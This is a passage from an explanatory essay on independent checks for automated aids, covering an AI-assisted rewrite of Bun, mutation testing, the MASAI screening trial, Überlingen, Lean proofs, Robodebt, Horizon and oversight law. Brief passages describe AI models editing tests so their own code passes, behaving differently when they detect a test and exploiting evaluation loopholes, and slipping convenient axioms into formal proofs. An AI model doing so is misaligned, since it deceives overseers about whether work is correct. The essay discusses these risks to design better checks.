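All the remedies so far depend on a reviewer's attention. A test or measurement that does not use the aid's data can reveal an error even when the aid's answer looks reasonable. On the Royal Majesty, the Loran-C receiver did not need the broken GPS cable. At the warfarin clinic, a second blood test on a different machine would reveal a faulty INR reading that a reviewer could not detect by studying the patient's record.

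A software project shows why such checks are becoming necessary. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one engineer would need more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, to read it all. An engineer who claimed to have read it all in 11 days could only have skimmed it. Reading every line carefully would cancel most of the time saved.

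In a rewrite like this, the old program is a separate source of evidence. An engineer can run the same JavaScript programs through both versions and investigate every difference without reading most of the code. One person can check much more this way, because a computer can compare thousands of results overnight and show the engineer only the mismatches.

The comparison will not reveal faults that the old version already had, and it covers only the programs someone chose to run. If 30,000 varied programs run without a mismatch, the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 for programs of that kind. That estimate does not cover an unusual computer or a deliberate attack that none of the programs imitates. The engineer can reserve the limited reading time for code where a mistake could be serious and tests are weak, such as password handling.

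Tests also lose their independence if the AI that writes the code can change them. A model that misunderstands a requirement may write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its test, and the test will pass. A team can reduce this risk by locking the existing tests and having someone else write new ones from the requirements. To check whether the tests still catch errors, it can apply the planted-error method through mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many cause a test to fail. If only 40 of 100 harmful changes cause a failure, passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the program is correct than it seems.

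In medicine, a separate measurement usually costs more. A second blood test takes up the patient's and the laboratory's time, and has errors of its own. The two tests stop being independent if their machines come to share a supplier or a calibration fluid, so someone should trace where the data come from whenever the equipment changes.

### Keeping reviewers able to check

A reviewer needs enough time to disagree. If a careful check of a warfarin dose takes four minutes, 100 recommendations take six hours and 40 minutes. A pharmacist with two hours has 72 seconds for each and must skip something. The service should either provide the extra hours or ask for fewer checks, because 100 hurried approvals would create a record of checking without the benefit of careful review.

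The reviewer also needs the authority to act. The lookouts on the Royal Majesty could check independently by eye, but they could only report to the second officer, who did not act. A designer should decide in advance who can stop the process and whom a reviewer can call when a colleague dismisses the evidence. Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a typed paragraph and a supervisor's signature, the override log will undercount disagreement.

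Time and authority are of little use to someone who has lost the skill to judge. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

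The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so other changes could explain the drop. The patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was below the earlier unaided rate. That gap could be chance, but it hints that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could quickly get used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp.

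A stronger follow-up would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for several months, then compare everyone's unaided performance on similar patients. It should also record where the doctors look and how long they spend, to help distinguish a lapse in attention, which might be reversed in a day, from lost skill, which would need retraining.

In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge expected hand skills to fade as well, so the study supports only part of her argument. It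 also suggests that practice should cover the judgement a reviewer needs, not only the physical task.

In the warfarin service, pharmacists could choose doses without the aid for one session every two weeks. The aid can still run in the background and show its recommendations before any prescription leaves the clinic, so patients keep its protection. If these sessions cover 5 percent of cases and each case takes three minutes longer, a clinic with 100 patients a day would spend an average of 15 extra minutes a day.

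The sessions would also measure how well the pharmacists can still dose warfarin without the aid. If specialists review 100 unaided decisions each quarter, a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 percent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The service could then arrange more practice while some of its staff still have the skill.

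## Deciding when an aid can be accepted without an independent check

Independent checks take time, and a service that checked everything would lose most of what automation saves. Some checks add more errors than they remove. The assessor therefore has to decide, for each use of an aid, whether people may act on its output directly.

### The questions and the possible answers

| Question | Favours acting on the output directly | Favours a check, or refusing the aid |
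|---|---|---|
| How much does an error cost, and can anyone undo it? | A wasted appointment | A death, a prison sentence or a wiped database |
| Has anyone measured performance in actual use? | Results from similar users and cases, with the same software version | Results from the developer's own test data |
| Would a failure show itself in time? | The aid stops and gives no answer | The aid gives a plausible wrong answer |
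| Does the human check improve the result? | Reviewers catch few real errors or overturn many good outputs | Reviewers catch most real errors |
| Who can contest the output? | The person affected can see the evidence and reach someone able to change the decision | The organisation relying on the output holds all the evidence |

The more harm an error does, the more evidence an assessor needs before accepting an aid without a check. Suppose a check costs £2 of staff time and catches 60 percent of the aid's errors, and each uncaught error does £10,000 of harm. Checking a case then prevents, on average, £6,000 of harm times the aid's error rate, so the check pays for itself only if the aid is wrong in more than one case in 3,000. (The case for checking is weaker still if the checker sometimes overturns correct outputs.) By the rule of three, it takes about 9,000 cases without an error to show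 that the error rate is below that threshold. If each error did £1 million of harm, it would take 900,000 such cases, or about 36 years' work for a clinic with 100 patients a day. The check should stay in that case because nobody will collect that much evidence.

Test results are also becoming a less reliable guide to how systems perform in actual use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

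The assessor can then choose one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Accept alone | A low enough error rate in actual use, or a mechanical check that covers the likely errors, and a way to detect a later decline |
| Accept with a check | Proof that the check catches the aid's real errors, and reviewers with the time and authority to act on what they find |
| Refuse, or narrow the use | None. This is the default when the evidence for the other two is missing and an error could do serious harm |

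Limiting an aid's use is often better than refusing it. A warfarin service might let the aid renew an unchanged dose without an independent check for adults whose last six INR readings were on target, and send everyone else to a pharmacist. The service should still review a random sample of the renewals, and restore the check when the software or the patients change.

### One radiologist instead of two

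The strongest case for removing a human check comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram even though radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

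*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. The final results followed in January 2026 and covered interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
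| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were the more important test, because a screening method can find more cancers overall and still miss fast-growing ones. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate 0.88 times that of standard reading (95 percent confidence interval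 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed narrowly, since the data are still compatible with an 18 percent rise, or about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

The researchers first analysed results from 80,033 women to check that detection had not fallen, then all the cancers found at screening, and finally the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. A missed cancer may not become apparent for many months, so they could not have answered the question with a shorter trial.

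MASAI supports removing the second reader for low-scoring examinations, but not the first, since a radiologist read every examination. It also tested the risk scores and the marks together, so a clinic that used the scores without showing the marks would be relying on a method the trial did not test. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is a real possibility because the AI group had 68 cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, compared with 45 in the other group, and some of these never become dangerous. However, about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more worrying.

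The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave that score to 93.5 percent. This is an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer selects the same examinations. A screening programme that upgrades should run both versions on its own past mammograms before trusting the old cut-off.

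Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that starting mainly requires integrating the software into existing IT systems. That may be all the installation takes, but each region should still count its own interval cancers.

Some eye clinics use AI without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system detected 87.2 percent of the cases of retinopathy it was looking for and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the other patients. It met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without a specialist checking its results. It missed about one case in eight, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a patient who returns every year gets another chance of detection. The same miss rate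 would be unacceptable for a fast-moving disease.

### The collision over Überlingen

Sometimes there is no time for a check, and a human override makes the outcome worse. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

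The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his order and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

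The Tupolev's crew had reasons to obey the controller. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. The crew's own manual treated TCAS as an addition to air traffic control. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier, but the rules were still unclear. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

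That rule is sensible for three reasons. The two TCAS units exchange data directly, so they don't depend on the controller's radar. They also coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, which works reliably only if both crews comply. The controller did not know which instructions TCAS had given the pilots, so his own instruction was not a check on them.

TCAS can fail, and pilots give stall and ground warnings priority over it. At Überlingen, it kept issuing descend instructions to the Boeing while the Tupolev was descending towards the same altitude. Engineers later changed the software so that it reverses its instructions sooner when one crew isn't complying. When pilots accept an aid without an independent check in an emergency, engineers still have plenty of time to check its design afterwards.

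### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a mechanical check can replace most of the human one. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

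Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel does not use the AI's explanation or confidence, so a wrong argument fails however persuasive it is. Anyone can rerun the check, and people who distrust the kernel can use a separately written one.

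The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. If an AI defined the permanent wrongly, or limited the theorem to an easier case, Lean could accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. An AI could also add a convenient assumption as an axiom. A person still has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms, which takes far less work than reading the whole proof. If there are two separately produced versions, a mathematician can also compare their statements.

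The same method would help less with the warfarin aid. A computer could prove that the aid's program always applies its dosing rule correctly, but not that the rule suits the patient or that the INR reading is right.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Its central fault was that it calculated correctly with an invalid rule. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients reported every fortnight with the annual totals held by the tax office. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

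Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half with no income. Averaging the annual total of $13,000 gives $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing, and so creates a debt for benefits the student was entitled to.

Staff had often asked employers for pay records before raising a debt. The new scheme dropped most of this work and left recipients to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

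As early as 2014, government lawyers advised officials that the law did not allow debts based on averaging in this way. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not file an appeal, which might have led to a public ruling. Carney's decision cleared one person's debt, but the scheme continued for everyone else. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

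Hiring people to review the calculations would not have helped, because the division was correct every time. Reviewers would have needed payslips, a separate source that showed when the person had earned the money. The right decision in 2015 was to narrow how the data match was used. Staff could have used it to choose which cases to investigate, then established the debts from pay records.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

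The UK Post Office also treated a computer's figures as proof of debt, and sent people to prison because of them. Starting in 1999, it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's UK arm. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches had to repay any shortfall they were responsible for. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded payment from the subpostmasters and often prosecuted them itself.

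The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, and compares this with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. This roughly sevenfold increase in convictions per year should have made someone suspect the new system. Horizon might instead have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but the Post Office could have tested that explanation by examining disputed branches in detail.

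Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems. The Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu staff could. In 2010, staff from both organisations discussed a bug that had caused discrepancies at about 40 branches, and the meeting note included a warning that disclosing it could affect cases in progress. Seema Misra went on trial that October. Nobody told her lawyers about the bug, and a court sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon, its accounting system, was reliable to claiming that the earth is flat. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in May 2024.

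English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. A 1984 law had required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the Post Office argued for a change. Law Gazette reports that the concern was that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. Parliament repealed the requirement with effect from 2000, and a presumption that computers work correctly replaced it.

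In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice summarised the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But the evidence of a fault was in error logs and support records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, so a subpostmaster needed the prosecutor's help to show that the software may have been faulty.

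The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It suggested that the reform cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts or fraud alerts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment debated in February 2026 would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A second version, in March, would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all had stricter requirements and their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt", according to Hansard. The sponsors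 withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of court procedure.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved draft rules on computer records and hearsay (statements made outside court) for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and left the hearsay rules unchanged. The presumption therefore remained in place after both the bill and those rule changes.

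The March amendment already addressed the committee's reasonable worry by exempting routine records that nobody disputes, which courts handle in huge numbers. Hansard records that Baroness Kidron raised a harder problem in the same debate, which is how a defendant can contest an error without access to the system that made it. A rule requiring the prosecution to disclose known bugs, similar complaints and records of remote access would help more than a general duty to show reliability, because a prosecutor could meet the general duty with a confident witness.

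The dispute now also covers Capture, an older accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The Post Office is opposing the first appeal against a conviction based on it. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that these convictions are unsafe.

### What the law asks for

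The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems partly by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company therefore can't easily advertise a system for one use and rule that use out in the manual. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. The Act deals with over-reliance separately, under human oversight.

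A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because training about automation bias reduced only some kinds of error in experiments by Skitka and colleagues.

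The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The rule would prevent one officer from copying another, but it might not have prevented some of the wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches. Suppose an officer wrongly confirms one lookalike in five. Two officers whose errors were unrelated would both confirm only one in 25, but if both are fooled by the same resemblance, the figure could be close to one in five. Checking where the suspect was at the time would be a better second step.

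The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the two-person rule is not yet binding. The Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, include most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases.

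Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. An organisation can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

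In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA explains the exemption in guidance revised in January 2026. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and a clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. To make this review possible, developers should describe the data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the clinician has no time for the review.

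Under these criteria, a warfarin aid that shows its inputs and reasoning might be exempt, while mammography software is a device. The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's earlier expectation that exempt software offer a choice of recommendations. The agency now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw a single diagnosis, although the earlier condition had a sensible aim, since a list might make clinicians think.

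"Independent review" in the FDA's sense is also weaker than an independent check. A pharmacist who reads the aid's reasons has already seen its answer and is using the same patient record as the aid. The exemption depends on whether clinicians are able to review the recommendation, so a hospital still has to find out whether its clinicians actually do.

### Whether required oversight makes things worse

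Ben Green thinks many such laws are mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override an algorithm, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to wrong advice and often override good advice. He also argues that because the policies are based on the assumption that oversight works, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Vendors and agencies can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, who then takes the blame when something goes wrong.

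The second objection is that weak oversight can itself cause harm. If a legislature accepts a system only because a human will review its output, and the reviewer catches nothing, the oversight requirement has caused the harm. Wisconsin's Supreme Court reasoned much like that legislature in 2016, when it let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as the score was not the deciding factor and came with written warnings. The court did not require evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

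Green proposes replacing this assumption with a burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision at all and that experiments support any planned human oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve this justification.

Defenders of human oversight reply that people do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also give reasons, take responsibility, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or take over when the system fails. A benefits officer who catches none of the algorithm's mistakes may still be the only person who can listen to a claimant. The three agree that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that person should do, and want lawmakers to specify the job and support it.

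Johann Laux, writing about the AI Act in 2023, accepts that individual overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He argues that institutions can be designed with this distrust built in, for example by having other people review the overseers and letting those affected challenge decisions. Courts and auditors already work this way, and societies keep them even though individuals make mistakes.

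The defenders' strongest evidence is the child-welfare study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which staff were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong. But those staff had their own information about each family, and Green objects to laws that require a person to be involved without ensuring that the person has comparable information.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what good oversight is than about what to do before anyone has shown that the oversight works. Green would keep the system out of use, while the defenders are more willing to introduce it with a reviewer and improve the arrangement. The defenders' approach is reasonable for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the order in which an office answers its letters. Green has the better case where an error can deprive someone of their liberty or income, because Robodebt and Horizon both ran for years after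 people inside the organisations had evidence against the systems.

Public approval of every algorithm would be slow, and a town council can't run a trial on the scale of MASAI. But before voting on the contract, the council could give its reviewers 200 past cases that include the algorithm's real errors, and publish how many of those errors they caught.
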